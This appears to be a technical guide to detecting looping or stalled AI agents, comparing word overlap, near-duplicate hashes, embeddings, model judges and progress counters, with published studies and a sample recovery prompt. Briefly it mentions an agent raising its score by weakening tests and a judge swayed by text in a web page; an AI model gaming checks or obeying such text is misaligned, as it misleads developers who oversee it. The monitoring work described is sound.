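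Word overlap can flag an agent that is making progress. Suppose an agent writes "I ran the tests 3 of 40 fail", fixes a test, and then writes "I ran the tests 2 of 40 fail". These statements share seven of nine distinct words and score 0.78, so the harness flags the agent. Changing the cut-off can't fix this, because any value low enough to catch the repeated plan also flags the progress report. Treating every changed number as a sign of progress would let a changing duration or line number hide a stall again.

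Jaccard similarity also ignores word order. "The test passes, the build fails" and "the build passes, the test fails" use the same five words and score 1. Comparing pairs of neighbouring words instead lowers that score to 3/7, or 0.43. But it also lowers the score of the coding agent's reworded plan from 0.73 to 6/13, or 0.46, so a harmless rewording now scores almost the same as a reversal of the facts.

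Synonyms are the biggest problem for word overlap. "I will fix the date format" and "Let me correct the date format" describe the same plan but share only three of nine words, a score of 0.33. "I will delete the date format" scores 0.71 against the first sentence, even though deleting the format is the opposite of fixing it. Word overlap is still useful for catching a model that repeats its last response with a word or two changed. It needs no additional model, and a developer can see exactly which words caused an alarm.

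### Near-duplicate hashes

Near-duplicate hashes give similar values for similar texts, unlike the hashes used for exact comparison. A harness can therefore estimate how much two responses overlap by keeping only a short fingerprint of each.

MinHash estimates Jaccard similarity. The harness hashes every distinct word in a response with k different hash functions and keeps only the smallest value from each function, so each response has a list of k numbers. To compare two responses, it counts the positions where their lists match.

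This works because, for a random hash function, every word in the two texts combined has the same chance of getting the smallest value. The two lists agree at that position exactly when the winning word is in both texts, which happens with probability |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. For the coding agent's two statements the probability is 8/11, so about 93 of 128 positions should agree. The estimate has a standard error of

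√(J(1 − J) / k)

which is about 0.04 here. That is larger than the gap between 0.73 and the cut-off of 0.75, so with 128 hash functions it is partly a matter of luck whether this pair triggers the alarm.

SimHash produces a single fingerprint of a text, for example 64 bits long. The harness starts with 64 counters at zero and hashes each word to 64 bits. Every 1 bit adds one to the counter at that position, and every 0 bit subtracts one. The fingerprint has a 1 wherever the counter is positive. Replacing one word moves each counter slightly, so most signs stay the same. Two unrelated texts differ in about 32 of the 64 bits, while the coding agent's two statements should differ in roughly 12.

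Both methods are useful for long observations, but a harness can compare ten-word sentences directly without them. If a test program prints 5,000 lines and includes a new duration in each run, an exact hash changes every time, while a near-duplicate hash barely changes, so nobody has to write a rule for finding the durations. The drawback is that a near-duplicate hash also barely changes when one line goes from "3 failed" to "2 failed". And because both methods rely on shared words, they count "fix" and "correct" as no more alike than any other two words.

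### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Developers train it on pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer or two versions of a sentence, until related texts get vectors that point in similar directions. "Fix the date format" and "correct the date format" then get similar vectors because the model has learned that people use "fix" and "correct" in similar contexts.

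Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors u and v agree in direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so only direction affects the result. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

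To find a loop, the harness has to turn these pairwise scores into one score per step. Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026), in *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*, take the highest similarity between the new response and any recent one:

s(vₜ, H) = max cos(vₜ, vₕ), over all vₕ in H

where vₜ is the vector of the new response and H holds the vectors of the recent ones. If the new response scores 0.41, 0.93 and 0.62 against the last three, its repetition score is 0.93. Because it takes the maximum, this score also catches an agent that alternates between two plans.

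When the score is the maximum similarity to any earlier response, one match is enough to make it high. A longer history gives more chances of a match, so a cut-off that works for the last five responses may be too low for the last fifty. A harness can compensate by requiring a high score in several consecutive steps, so that an agent that briefly returns to an earlier idea doesn't set off the alarm.

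Sharma and colleagues built their score for a layer of software that decides whether a chatbot should answer, change its answer or refuse. The score runs alongside detectors for unsafe content, low confidence, questions beyond the model's knowledge and an unsuitable tone. It works just as well on an agent's responses, but the developer has to choose what the harness embeds. If it embeds only the text, it misses an agent that makes tool calls without writing anything. If it embeds the calls as well, long file paths and code may outweigh the sentence that states the plan.

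Researchers were comparing a chatbot's responses with each other before agents were built on language models. *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* (Sandbank, Shmueli-Scheuer and colleagues, 2017) looked for customer-service conversations that had gone so badly that a human should step in. One signal was similarity between the bot's own responses, since a bot that can't interpret a customer's message tends to repeat the same few sentences. The paper combined this with signs from the customer, such as rephrasing a question. On logs from two commercial systems, signals of this kind improved the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by around 20% over using the text of the conversation alone. An unattended coding agent has no customer who rephrases the question or gets angry, so its harness has to rely on the agent's own record.

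### Why a cut-off does not transfer

A similarity score needs a cut-off before it can trigger an alarm. DeepEval, a library for testing applications built on language models, uses two cut-offs to grade an agent's run. The run gets full marks for this part of the test if the highest similarity between its outputs stays below a threshold that the developer sets. It gets 0.5 at or above that threshold, and zero above 0.95, where the library treats the outputs as essentially identical.

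The meaning of a cosine similarity score depends on the embedding model, so 0.95 doesn't mean "95% the same". Some models place almost all texts in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated sentences score high.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose one model gives every text a vector of length 1, with two unrelated texts scoring 0 and two loosely related ones scoring 0.5. A second model produces the same vectors but adds an identical component of length m to each, at right angles to everything else. A pair that scored s under the first model now scores

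(s + m²) / (1 + m²)

With m = 2, the unrelated pair rises from 0 to 0.8 and the loosely related pair from 0.5 to 0.9. Both models rank the pairs in the same order, so neither is better at recognising similar meaning. But with a cut-off of 0.85, the loosely related pair counts as a repeat under the second model and not under the first. Real models differ in more complicated ways, so a developer can't use this formula to convert a cut-off from one model to another.

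The right similarity cut-off also depends on the kind of text. Sentences from a general collection cover many subjects, whereas one agent's responses all concern the same task and often follow a template. The agent that converts forty files may write "Now I will convert parser.py" and then "Now I will convert reader.py". These sentences differ only in the file name, so they are likely to score high under any embedding model. A cut-off chosen for customer conversations could flag this agent as stalled at its second file.

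Embedding models accept only a limited amount of text, and some programs silently drop the rest. Two long outputs that differ only near the end can then get the same vector.

A developer therefore has to set the cut-off using records from the agent itself and the embedding model that the harness will use. One way is to compute the repetition score for every step of runs that ended well and choose a value that very few of those steps exceed. The proportion has to be very small because the harness checks every step. If 1% of productive steps exceed the cut-off and the errors are independent, an eighty-step run has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁸⁰). In practice the errors will cluster, because an agent that writes one formulaic response tends to write more.

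Sharma and colleagues let the cut-off vary with the situation:

τ = τ_base + α · sensitivity(c) − β · trust(u)

Here c is the subject of the conversation, u is the user's history, and α and β set how much each of them counts. In the paper's example, the safety threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.95 for medical questions, which the paper describes as stricter. For repetition, raising the threshold would make the check more lenient, because a high repetition score triggers the alarm. Adjusting the threshold to the task is reasonable, but a developer who reuses this formula to detect stalls needs to change the signs.

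### Model judges

A language model, often called a judge in this role, can compare responses without a numerical cut-off. The harness sends the model part of the record with a question and acts on the answer.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used a judge in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* because they were giving agents unusually large budgets. They were measuring how test scores rise as models are allowed more tokens. In their main experiment, each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens and allowed up to 999 submitted answers. After every submission that did not end the run, they prompted the agent to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. An agent with no new ideas could have used millions of tokens rewording one answer.

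Their "repetition guard" runs whenever the agent submits an answer. It looks for the agent's most recent consecutive turns that contain only submissions. If it finds three or more, it sends them all to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asks whether they are semantically equivalent. The researchers set the judge's temperature to 0 to make its answers as repeatable as possible. The agent's run ends if the judge answers SAME and continues if it answers DIFFERENT.

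Stopping the search at the first other tool call makes sense for coding tasks, where the real answer is the state of the files. An agent can submit two different solutions with the same words if it edits the files in between. If it has run no commands between submissions, the files can't have changed.

The guard follows another rule for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, where the agent submits a short Python function. It ignores other tool calls and considers every submission in the run. McFadyen and colleagues explain that this avoids penalising long stretches of exploratory computation. The rule can still be harsher, since three equivalent functions can end the run however much the agent computed between them. It can also be more lenient. If the judge takes the question literally, one early answer that differs from the rest will keep the verdict at DIFFERENT,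 even if the agent then submits the same function ten times.

The meaning of a SAME verdict depends on the feedback the agent was getting. In half of the main experiment, the program told the agent whether each answer was correct and ended the run at the first fully correct one. On benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring, three equivalent submissions in this half mean that the agent gave the same wrong answer three times, so it had stalled. In the other half, the agent received only the message "Your answer has been saved", and the run continued until the guard stopped it or the budget ran out. An agent that had already solved the problem would have no reason to change its answer, so it would trigger the guard too. Stopping it would still save tokens, but the harness would be wrong to report it as stalled.

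The guard's judge only has to compare a handful of answers to one problem. Judging an entire run is harder. Gemini CLI does this in addition to its exact checks on text and tool calls. At the start of a turn, it may send recent history to a language model and ask whether the agent is in a loop. It counts turns from the user's latest prompt, so if the user writes every twenty turns, the count never gets high enough for a check.

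The release notes for version 0.33.0 list a change meant to reduce false positives from this judge (Google, 2026). The first check moved from turn 30 to turn 40, and the default interval between checks increased from 3 turns to 10. The program can still adjust the interval during a run, but the minimum rose from 5 turns to 7, so a run of 100 turns would include at most nine checks.

The same change also gave the judge the user's request along with the history. Without the request, forty similar edits by the agent with forty files look like a loop, even though the user asked for them. Google also rewrote the judge's instructions, which now name batch work across files as an exception and require the judge to examine the arguments of each call, including file paths, line numbers and content. Two edits with the same tool then count as different if they affect different files.

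The new instructions also no longer assume that the judge can see tool results, because the program trims them from the history before sending it. This may not matter much for the coding agent. Edits are tool calls too, so the judge can still see that the agent has run the tests three times without editing anything. An agent that polls a build server is harder to judge without results, because it makes the same calls whether the job is advancing or has hung.

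A false alarm from the judge can also lead users to turn off the other checks. When Gemini CLI reports a loop, it offers the user a dialog to turn off detection for the rest of the session, a feature that Google's *Gemini CLI Changelog* (2025) announced. The setting disables all loop detection, so a user tired of the judge's false alarms during a batch edit may also lose the exact checks.

Some judges grade the whole conversation. Future AGI's *Customer Agent* evaluation gives a model the full exchange between a customer and an automated agent. The model rates how often the agent got stuck in loops (never, occasionally, frequently or always) and explains the rating in plain language. These ratings can help a company compare two versions of its bot. They are less useful for deciding whether to interrupt a run, because the harness can't determine from "occasionally" whether the agent is stuck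 now.

### Cost, delay and errors

The methods differ in speed by several orders of magnitude. Counting shared words takes far less than a millisecond for an ordinary response. Sharma and colleagues give a total time of about 20 to 50 milliseconds for their five detectors, including the embedding comparison. A model judge takes about 1.5 seconds in Microloop's benchmark. At these speeds, checking every step of an eighty-step run would add at most 4 seconds with embeddings and about 2 minutes with a judge.

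| Method | Time per check | Repeats it misses | False alarms it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Well under 1 ms | The same plan in other words | Progress reports that differ by one number |
| Embeddings | Up to about 50 ms | Repeats that score below the cut-off | Formulaic messages about different files |
| Model judge | About 1.5 s | Loops that start and end between checks | Batch work, if the judge doesn't know the task |

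A judge also uses tokens. If it reads the same history as the agent at the same price per token, one check every ten turns adds roughly 10% to the cost of input. A smaller judge or a shorter history reduces this. McFadyen and colleagues left the judge's tokens out of their budgets, which is appropriate for measuring the agent, but a company running a harness pays for both the agent and the judge.

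Checking less often saves money but delays the alarm. If the coding agent starts rewording its useless plan at step 10 and the judge first runs at step 40, the agent can waste thirty steps. A repetition score based on embeddings could reach its cut-off at step 11, but it is more likely to be wrong that early because two similar statements are much weaker evidence than thirty.

A harness can combine the methods in a cascade, so that the slow ones run only when needed. Sharma and colleagues arrange their detectors in four levels and calculate the average delay from the share of queries that finish at each one:

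0.7 · 1 + 0.2 · 5 + 0.08 · 20 + 0.02 · 50 ≈ 4.3 ms

The figures come from rough estimates for each level, and the last level is an optional validator that takes 50 milliseconds. Replacing it with a judge that takes 1.5 seconds would raise the average to about 33 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the agent's own requests.

But this cascade would be a poor design for finding stalls, because 90% of queries finish before the embedding comparison at the third level. The first level looks for forbidden words and patterns, so "I will rerun the test suite" could pass there every time without being compared to earlier responses. In a cascade for stalls, the fast checks should be able to flag a response as suspicious but not to clear it. The harness might embed every response and send only the most similar 5% to a judge, which would add about 125 milliseconds per step on average with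 the timings above. The embedding cut-off should then be fairly low, since the judge can reject a false match but can't catch repeats that aren't sent to it.

The judge can also be wrong. As with the model that reviewed code paths for Hou and colleagues, its verdict on a borderline case can change from one run to the next. The judge also reads whatever the agent has read. If a web page in the record contains the sentence "this process is working correctly", the judge may treat it as evidence, which a count of shared words or a cosine can't do. A harness can limit that risk by sending the judge only the agent's own responses and tool calls, but this hides the results that would show whether anything had changed.

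## Telling a stall from useful repetition

Even a perfect comparison can only show that an agent has repeated itself, not that it has stalled. An agent that polls a build server may get the same answer, "pending", many times before the job ends. Chen and colleagues would count the second "pending" as a looping action, but asking again is the best the agent can do, and stopping it would be a mistake.

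Retries can also look like a stall. If a web service rejects a request because the agent has sent too many, the agent should wait and send the identical request again. Error code 429 (too many requests) or 503 (service unavailable) points to a fault that may pass, while 404 (not found) usually doesn't, so a harness can tolerate more repeats after a 429 or 503 than after a 404. Sometimes the repetition is the task itself, as when a developer asks an agent to run an unreliable test twenty times to see how often it fails. Batch work, such as converting forty files, also repeats by design.

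Repetition is common even in runs that succeed. In *TokenEconomizer*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 60 runs of a coding agent on real software issues, ten from each of six code repositories. They reduced every failing output to a signature, the first error line in a standard form, and found that a signature recurred in 45 runs. Of those runs, 36 succeeded and nine failed. Only ten of the 60 runs failed, so an alarm at the first repeated error would have caught 90% of the failures. But only 20% of its alarms would have been for runs that failed, and picking runs at random would have been almost as accurate, at 17%.

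*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) found a closer link in an agent that tries to open a mechanical puzzle. Trials with more action loops had lower success rates (correlation −0.69). The agent eventually broke out of its loops, but the wasted actions often used up its budget before it had solved the puzzle.

Comparing responses can also miss a stall. Suppose the coding agent changes the date function in a new way at every step and gets a new error every time. After thirty steps the function is no closer to working, but comparing the responses will not have raised an alarm.

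### IBM's study of 1,575 runs

*Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* reports the most direct test of whether software can separate useful from useless repetition. George, Ray and colleagues at IBM (2025) distinguish productive cycles, in which each repeated call advances the task, from bad cycles, which yield nothing new. They built a stock-market assistant in which a supervising agent passes work to a search agent and a stock agent. They wrote 525 user prompts about share prices, comparisons, analyses, forecasts, news and trends, and ran each under three sets of instructions (poor, good and strict), for a total of 1,575 runs.

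The researchers labelled a run an error cycle if it ended in an error because it had reached the framework's recursion limit. They read the runs without errors by hand, and labelled a run a silent cycle if the agent kept regenerating information it already had, with identical outputs. Together, there were 57 of these bad cycles, or 3.6% of the runs. All other runs counted as healthy, including those in which the agent took an unnecessary step when it already had the data. Flagging such a run therefore counts as a false alarm, even though a developer might want to know about it.

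George and colleagues compared four methods on these runs:

- The call-graph method counts how often each operation calls each other operation. It flags a run if any count exceeds μ + mσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts in that run.
- The call-stack method puts the operations in order of time and counts every sequence of three or more. It flags a run if any sequence occurs more than μ + kσ times.
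- The semantic method embeds the outputs of operations that have the same parent operation, and flags a run if the cosine similarity of any pair exceeds a cut-off.
- The hybrid applies the call-stack method first and the semantic method only to the runs it flags.

| Method | Cut-off | Bad cycles found (of 57) | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call graph | μ + 1.4σ | 25 | 525 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
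| Call stack | μ + 0.5σ | 50 | about 114 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Semantic | similarity over 0.85 | 52 | 267 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Hybrid | μ + 0.5σ, then over 0.83 | 49 | about 30 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of bad cycles that the method detects. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either one is low.

The call-graph method fails partly because healthy runs also make some calls very often. Its formula also fails when a run contains only two kinds of call. The larger count is then always exactly one standard deviation above the mean, so it can never exceed a cut-off of 1.4, even if the agent makes one of the calls a thousand times.

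The call-stack method has the opposite tendency. Suppose 90 of the 100 sequences in a run occur once and ten occur twice. The mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation 0.3, which puts the cut-off at 1.25, so one sequence occurring twice is enough to trigger an alarm. That explains the high recall and why a second check helps so much. The second check, the semantic step, removed about 84 of the 114 false alarms and lost only one of the 50 bad cycles, and it had to run on only about a tenth of the runs.

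The semantic method's false alarms came mainly from one tool, which returns daily share prices. An embedding model produces similar embeddings for two companies' price tables even when the prices differ substantially. Any agent that handles tables, logs or sensor readings could have the same problem.

The hybrid's advantage is smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract compares the hybrid's F1 of 0.72 with 0.08 for structural methods, but 0.08 is the call-graph score. The call-stack method is also structural and reached 0.45. The researchers also tuned each method's parameters on the same runs they used to report its results, so performance on new data may well be lower.

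With only 57 bad cycles, the recall estimates are also imprecise. If the runs were independent, detecting 49 of the 57 would be compatible with a true recall between about 75% and 93%, but the runs aren't fully independent, since each prompt appears three times. All four methods also judged complete runs, whereas a harness that stops a run at step 13 has to compute the mean and standard deviation from only those 13 steps.

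### False alarms when stalls are rare

The semantic method found 52 of 57 bad cycles, but 267 of its 319 alarms (about five in six) were false. About three in eight of the hybrid's alarms were false.

The cause is the base rate, the share of runs that contain a bad cycle at all. The semantic method flagged 17.6% of the healthy runs. That rate would be tolerable if half the runs were bad, but there were 1,518 healthy runs and only 57 bad ones. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of healthy runs that a detector flags, its precision is

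precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

For the hybrid, r is 0.86 and f about 0.02. If both stay the same while the base rate changes, the precision changes considerably:

| Share of runs with a bad cycle | Precision, semantic method | Precision, hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 31% |
| 3.6% (IBM's runs) | 16% | 62% |
| 20% | 56% | 92% |

A company with 10,000 runs a day and a base rate of 1% would have 100 bad cycles a day. The hybrid would find 86 of them and raise about 196 false alarms. If every alarm interrupts a person, most interruptions would be unnecessary. If the company then halves how often its agent stalls, the detector's precision falls further, even with no change to the detector.

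For the same reason, accuracy is a poor measure of a stall detector. The hybrid classified 98% of IBM's runs correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would have scored 96%.

A second check can raise precision without losing much recall, provided that it doesn't simply repeat the first check's errors. In *CANDID*, rules can flag an agent for scrolling or waiting several times in a row, which is often harmless. The harness then prompts a model to judge independently whether the next action would continue a loop without progress. The prompt leaves out the evidence that triggered the rule, because a model that reads "the detector found four repeats" may be inclined to agree.

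### Signs that the task is advancing

The second check can also look for progress. The easiest sign to check is a changed observation. A build job that goes from "12% complete" to "15% complete" is advancing even though the agent is repeating the same call. But an observation can change only because it includes a timestamp, and a useful poll can keep returning the same answer.

Hashes of the source files are harder to misread. If the harness keeps all of them, it can tell whether the agent has produced a new version of the code. This exposes an agent that makes an edit, undoes it and makes it again, because the hashes repeat. However, the check also counts useless edits as new versions.

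Test results come closest to measuring what the developer wants. The harness can record the highest number of tests passed so far and count the steps since that number last rose. Using the best result instead of the latest one allows for a large change that breaks ten tests before it fixes twenty. An agent can raise the number by weakening a test, so the harness should count only tests that the agent can't edit. During research or reading, when there may be no tests, the harness can count files opened for the first time or new search results. This count is the weakest of these signs because an agent would also raise it by opening irrelevant files.

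A simple way to join the two kinds of evidence is to require both:

alarm if repeats ≥ k and steps since last progress ≥ n

With k = 4 and n = 3, the coding agent that reruns its failing test from step 10 still triggers the alarm at step 13. The agent that converts forty files may repeat its test command forty times, but each converted file resets the second count.

That rule can't catch an agent that stalls without repeating itself. For such runs, the harness needs a limit that applies even when nothing repeats, and Li and colleagues derive theirs from experience. For each repository, they take the number of turns that successful runs needed, pick a high percentile and add a margin:

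B = β · Qₚ(turns of earlier successful runs), with β > 1

If 90% of the successful runs in a repository took 40 turns or fewer and β is 1.25, the budget is 50 turns. When a run exceeds the budget, a model judge decides whether the agent is stuck or working on a hard task, rather than the run stopping automatically. A repeated error signature or a dense stretch of errors also triggers the judge. Its input is the recent commands, the edited files, the error signatures and some running counts. Li and colleagues had good reason not to rely on length alone. In the Matplotlib repository, failed runs took 45 turns and successful ones 20, but in Sphinx the figures were 36 and 31, too close for a turn limit to separate them.

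### The Stalling Index

Repetition and progress can also go into a single number. Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo (2026), in *Dialogue Telemetry*, defined one for automated interviews. In their simulation, an agent questions a witness about a missing hiker and has to fill in eight categories, such as location, time and medical needs. Each category has a completeness score from 0 to 1, and Δv is the amount by which an answer raises it. The Stalling Index is high when the agent keeps returning to one category, gets similar answers and learns little:

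SI = β · SI_disc + (1 − β) · SI_sem

SI_disc = (r − 1)/W · D(Δv)

SI_sem = (1 + cos(e, e_prev))/2 · D(Δv)

D(Δv) = 1 − min(1, λ · Δv)

Here W is the number of recent turns considered, and r is the most times any one category came up in those turns. The vector e represents the answers so far about a repeated category, and e_prev is its value when the agent last asked about that category. If several categories repeat, the program averages SI_sem over them, and if none does, SI_sem is zero. The factor D shrinks the index when the agent has just learned something. The researchers set W = 3, λ = 5 and β = 0.5 for the kind of embedding model they used, and set the alarm to trigger when the index exceeds 0.20.

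Suppose two of the last three questions, including the latest, were about the location. The cosine is 0.9, and the latest answer raised the completeness score by only 0.02. Then D is 0.9, SI_disc is 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.30, SI_sem is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86, and the index is 0.58, well above the limit. If the same answer had raised the score by 0.14, the index would have been just under 0.20. The index would have been zero with a gain of 0.2 or more, however similar the answers were.

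The gain matters much more than the similarity, because the vector e is the sum of the vectors of all answers in the category and so always resembles its previous value. Even if the second answer has nothing in common with the first, the cosine between the old and new values of e is 0.71 and the index is 0.53. The researchers' program also rescales some of these values, so the numbers it reports differ from those the bare formula gives. A harness that uses the formula needs, above all, a reliable measure of Δv.

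Panagopoulos and colleagues tested the index on two constructed interviews of 20 turns each, in which a language model wrote the witness's answers. The index stayed below the limit throughout the efficient interview and detected both stalls they had inserted in the other. The test checks little more than whether the formula works as intended, because they defined a stall as consecutive questions on one category with gains of at most 0.05, which is almost what the index measures.

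A second experiment shows more about the drawbacks of discouraging repetition. The researchers trained interviewing agents by reinforcement learning, 25 times for each variant. When repetition only lost time, an agent that could see the index completed all eight categories by the end of training. An otherwise identical agent that also lost reward for a high index became too cautious and completed 6.6. The penalty helped when the simulated interview ended as soon as the index reached 0.10. In that case, the agent with the penalty completed 7.2 categories and the one without it completed 2.4.

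The index also needs a fixed list of things to find out. A coding agent might use the list of required tests, but an agent with an open research question has no obvious equivalent.

### The Loop Ratio

*TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agents from their records, avoids the need for such a list by looking only at states of the environment. A cycle is a stretch of the run that starts and ends in the same state without passing through any other state twice. One cycle is not yet a fault, because an agent may enter a dead end and come back. It becomes a loop when the agent immediately goes through the identical cycle again. The Loop Ratio is the share of all actions that belong to such repeats:

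LR = actions in repeated cycles / total actions

Take an agent that moves around a grid and starts in cell A, with a wall above it:

| Action | Cell afterwards | Counts as a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Right | B | No |
| Left | A | No (first return to A) |
| Up | A | No (first attempt at the wall) |
| Up | A | Yes |
| Up | A | Yes |
| Up | A | Yes |
| Down | C | No |
| Down | D | No |

Three of the eight actions repeat the cycle before them, so the Loop Ratio is 37.5%. The trip to B and back doesn't count as repetition, and neither does the first attempt at the wall.

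The published formula and pseudocode give different results when an agent alternates between two cells. If the agent goes from A to B and back three times, the formula counts overlapping cycles and gives 100%, while the pseudocode, followed literally, gives zero. A developer who adopts the measure should test this case first.

On FrozenLake, a benchmark of such grid puzzles, the ratio ranged from zero for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 63.3% for Mistral-7B. A model with a low ratio can still fail most of the puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B had a ratio of 5.4% but solved only 12% of them, whereas Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a ratio of 32.0% and solved 59%. However, each of four models that *TIDE* examined more closely tended to do worse on the tasks where it looped more. The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing runs of one agent than for ranking different agents.

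It also can't tell useful waiting from a stall. If the state includes only what the agent can see, a build server that keeps returning "pending" looks the same as the wall.

### Progress counters

In a company with dozens of agents, the program that watches for stalls may not have access to the agents' records. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format in which agents report their condition to a central server. Each agent regularly sends a short message, called a heartbeat, to show that it is running. A separate part of the agent's program could keep sending heartbeats while the main loop hangs, so the message can also carry a counter, `progressSeq`, that the agent increases as its work advances.

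The agent declares in advance, in a field named `stallAfterSec`, how long the counter may go without rising. If the agent has a task in progress and the counter hasn't risen for that long, the server marks the agent as stalled. The next increase clears the mark. Tasks waiting for a person's approval, input or another agent don't count, which removes one large source of false alarms.

But the draft counts every completed model call, tool call or message as progress, so the rule detects agents that hang but not agents that loop. The coding agent that runs its failing test twenty times completes twenty model calls and twenty tool calls, so its counter rises by 40 and the server never marks it as stalled. A harness could send a second counter that rises only when the project reaches a new state or another test passes. The protocol's designers published it as a working draft, version 0.1, to invite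 comments, and they report no tests of how well the rule works.

### Setting the threshold from logged runs

All these measures need a threshold, and published values are at best a starting point. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of agents' mistakes, examines agents at the third identical action and treats the sixth as an extreme case. It uses the third because three repeats already exceed normal human trial and error. That is a sensible reason to start at three, but it is a judgement about people and does not apply to an agent that polls a server.

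As with similarity cut-offs, a developer can choose a better threshold by using records of the agent's own runs. For each run that stalled, someone marks the step where useful work ended. A program then replays the records at several thresholds and notes how soon each would have raised the alarm and how many productive runs it would have interrupted. The records should come from a period when the detector only logged its alarms, because once it interrupts an agent, nobody can tell whether the agent would have recovered by itself.

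Suppose a developer has records of 950 productive runs and 50 stalled ones, and tries three values of k, the number of identical steps that triggers an alarm:

| k | Steps wasted before the alarm | Stalled runs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 48 | 95 |
| 5 | 4 | 46 | 19 |
| 10 | 9 | 40 | 2 |

A higher k means a longer delay, more missed stalls and fewer false alarms. To weigh these against each other, the developer needs a common unit, such as steps. Suppose a missed stall wastes 90 steps before the cap ends the run. If a false alarm wastes 2 steps, because the harness just adds a message to the next request, the total loss is 466 steps at k = 3, 582 at k = 5 and 1,264 at k = 10, so k = 3 is best. If a false alarm wastes 20 steps of work, the totals are 2,176, 924 and 1,300, and k = 5 is best. If a person has to look at the run after each false alarm, and the developer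 counts that as 200 steps, the totals are 19,276, 4,344 and 1,660, and k = 10 is best.

The same detector can therefore use several thresholds, a low one for a mild response and higher ones for responses that do more harm when they are wrong. The figures above are invented, but the method works with any measure, including a similarity score or the Stalling Index.

Polling tools need their own settings. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, has a separate detector for them that counts calls as repeats only when both the arguments and the result are the same. It identifies these tools by words such as "status", "poll", "check" or "wait" in their names. This is convenient but unreliable, since it would include a tool called `check_spelling` and miss one called `get_job`. Developers know which of their tools poll and can mark them directly.

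Even with the right tools marked, a count of identical results is an awkward limit. In an example from PraisonAI's documentation, the harness warns after 5 identical calls and blocks the tool after 10. If the agent polls once a minute, a build that normally takes 20 minutes would exceed both limits. A time limit based on how long such jobs usually take is safer, and it doesn't depend on how often the agent polls. Gosmar and colleagues likewise recommend setting time limits for each agent and, where useful, each type of task, since images and 3D models can take far longer to produce than text.

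Finally, the developer should test the threshold on runs that weren't used to choose it. The developer has to split the runs by task, because using one run of a prompt to set the threshold and another to test it will make the threshold look better than it is. In IBM's data, this would mean keeping all three runs of each prompt in the same set.

The test set also has to be large enough to reveal rare errors. A detector that raises no false alarms in 100 productive runs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 3%, because a detector with that rate would pass the same test about one time in twenty. At 10,000 productive runs a day, that rate would mean 300 false alarms a day. Ruling out a rate above 0.3% takes about 1,000 productive runs without a false alarm, and the developer has to repeat the test when a new model, tool or kind of task changes how the agent behaves.

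## The first response: a changed prompt

The first response to an alarm should do little harm if the alarm is false. A recovery prompt does less harm in that case than stopping the run, and it needs no extra request because it goes in the one that was due anyway.

In the coding agent's run, the alarm comes at step 13, with the fourth identical test result. The harness adds the message after that result and sends the request for step 14. The message arrives in the same stream of text as the task, the earlier responses and the test output, because the model has no separate channel for warnings. Tags around the message can help the model distinguish it from tool output or a new user request.

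The detector keeps running after the message, so the developer has to decide whether to keep or reset its count. If the count is kept and the agent ignores the message and runs the test again at step 14, the second alarm comes at once, as it should. But if the agent edits the function at step 14, runs the test at step 15 and still gets the old error, that result is the fifth copy of the same fingerprint in the window. The harness would then flag an agent that did what the message asked. Resetting the count avoids this mistake, but it lets an agent that ignores the message run the test four more times before the next alarm. A better rule is to reset the count only when a source file has changed.

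The harness may also compress the history before the message has worked, and the summary may leave out the instruction to stop repeating. To prevent that, the harness can attach the message to every request until the agent makes progress, without storing the copies in the record. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* does this with the agent's plan.

Recovery prompts also need their own limit. Without one, they can keep a run going forever, as in the NVIDIA assistant that Hou and colleagues examined.

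### Writing the message

For the coding agent, the message at step 13 could read:

```
You have run "pytest tests" four times, in steps 10 to 13.
Each run ended with the same error:

  time data '07/10/2026' does not match format '%Y-%m-%d'

No source file has changed since the first of these runs.

So far you have opened the file with the date function and
searched for the code that calls it. You have not edited
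anything.

Your next step must do one of the following:
- change the code that causes this error
- find out something you do not know yet, such as where the
  test gets this date
- call report_blocked and state what you would need to go on

If you have a reason to expect a different result from the
same command, state the reason and run it again.
```

The harness can fill in the facts from its own records. The command and the error are in the log, and hashes of the source files show that they have not changed. A developer writes the rest of the prompt once as a template.

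A message that names the repeated action helps little unless it also gives the result. Chen and colleagues took 150 points at which Qwen3-8B had looped, rebuilt the record in several versions and sampled the next action from each. When the record stopped before the repeated action had first run, the model chose that action in 73.7% of samples. Adding a note that the action had been proposed but not run left the rate nearly unchanged, at 73.9%. When the note also stated what the action would return, the rate fell to 29.0%.

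The same experiment shows that quoting the last result can also discourage useful retries. At 80 other points, calling again was reasonable because an earlier call had returned something different. The note with the result cut the rate of repeat calls at those points from 66.7% to 20.6%. The example therefore ends by allowing a repeat for a stated reason. For instance, an agent that polls a build server can answer that the job is still running.

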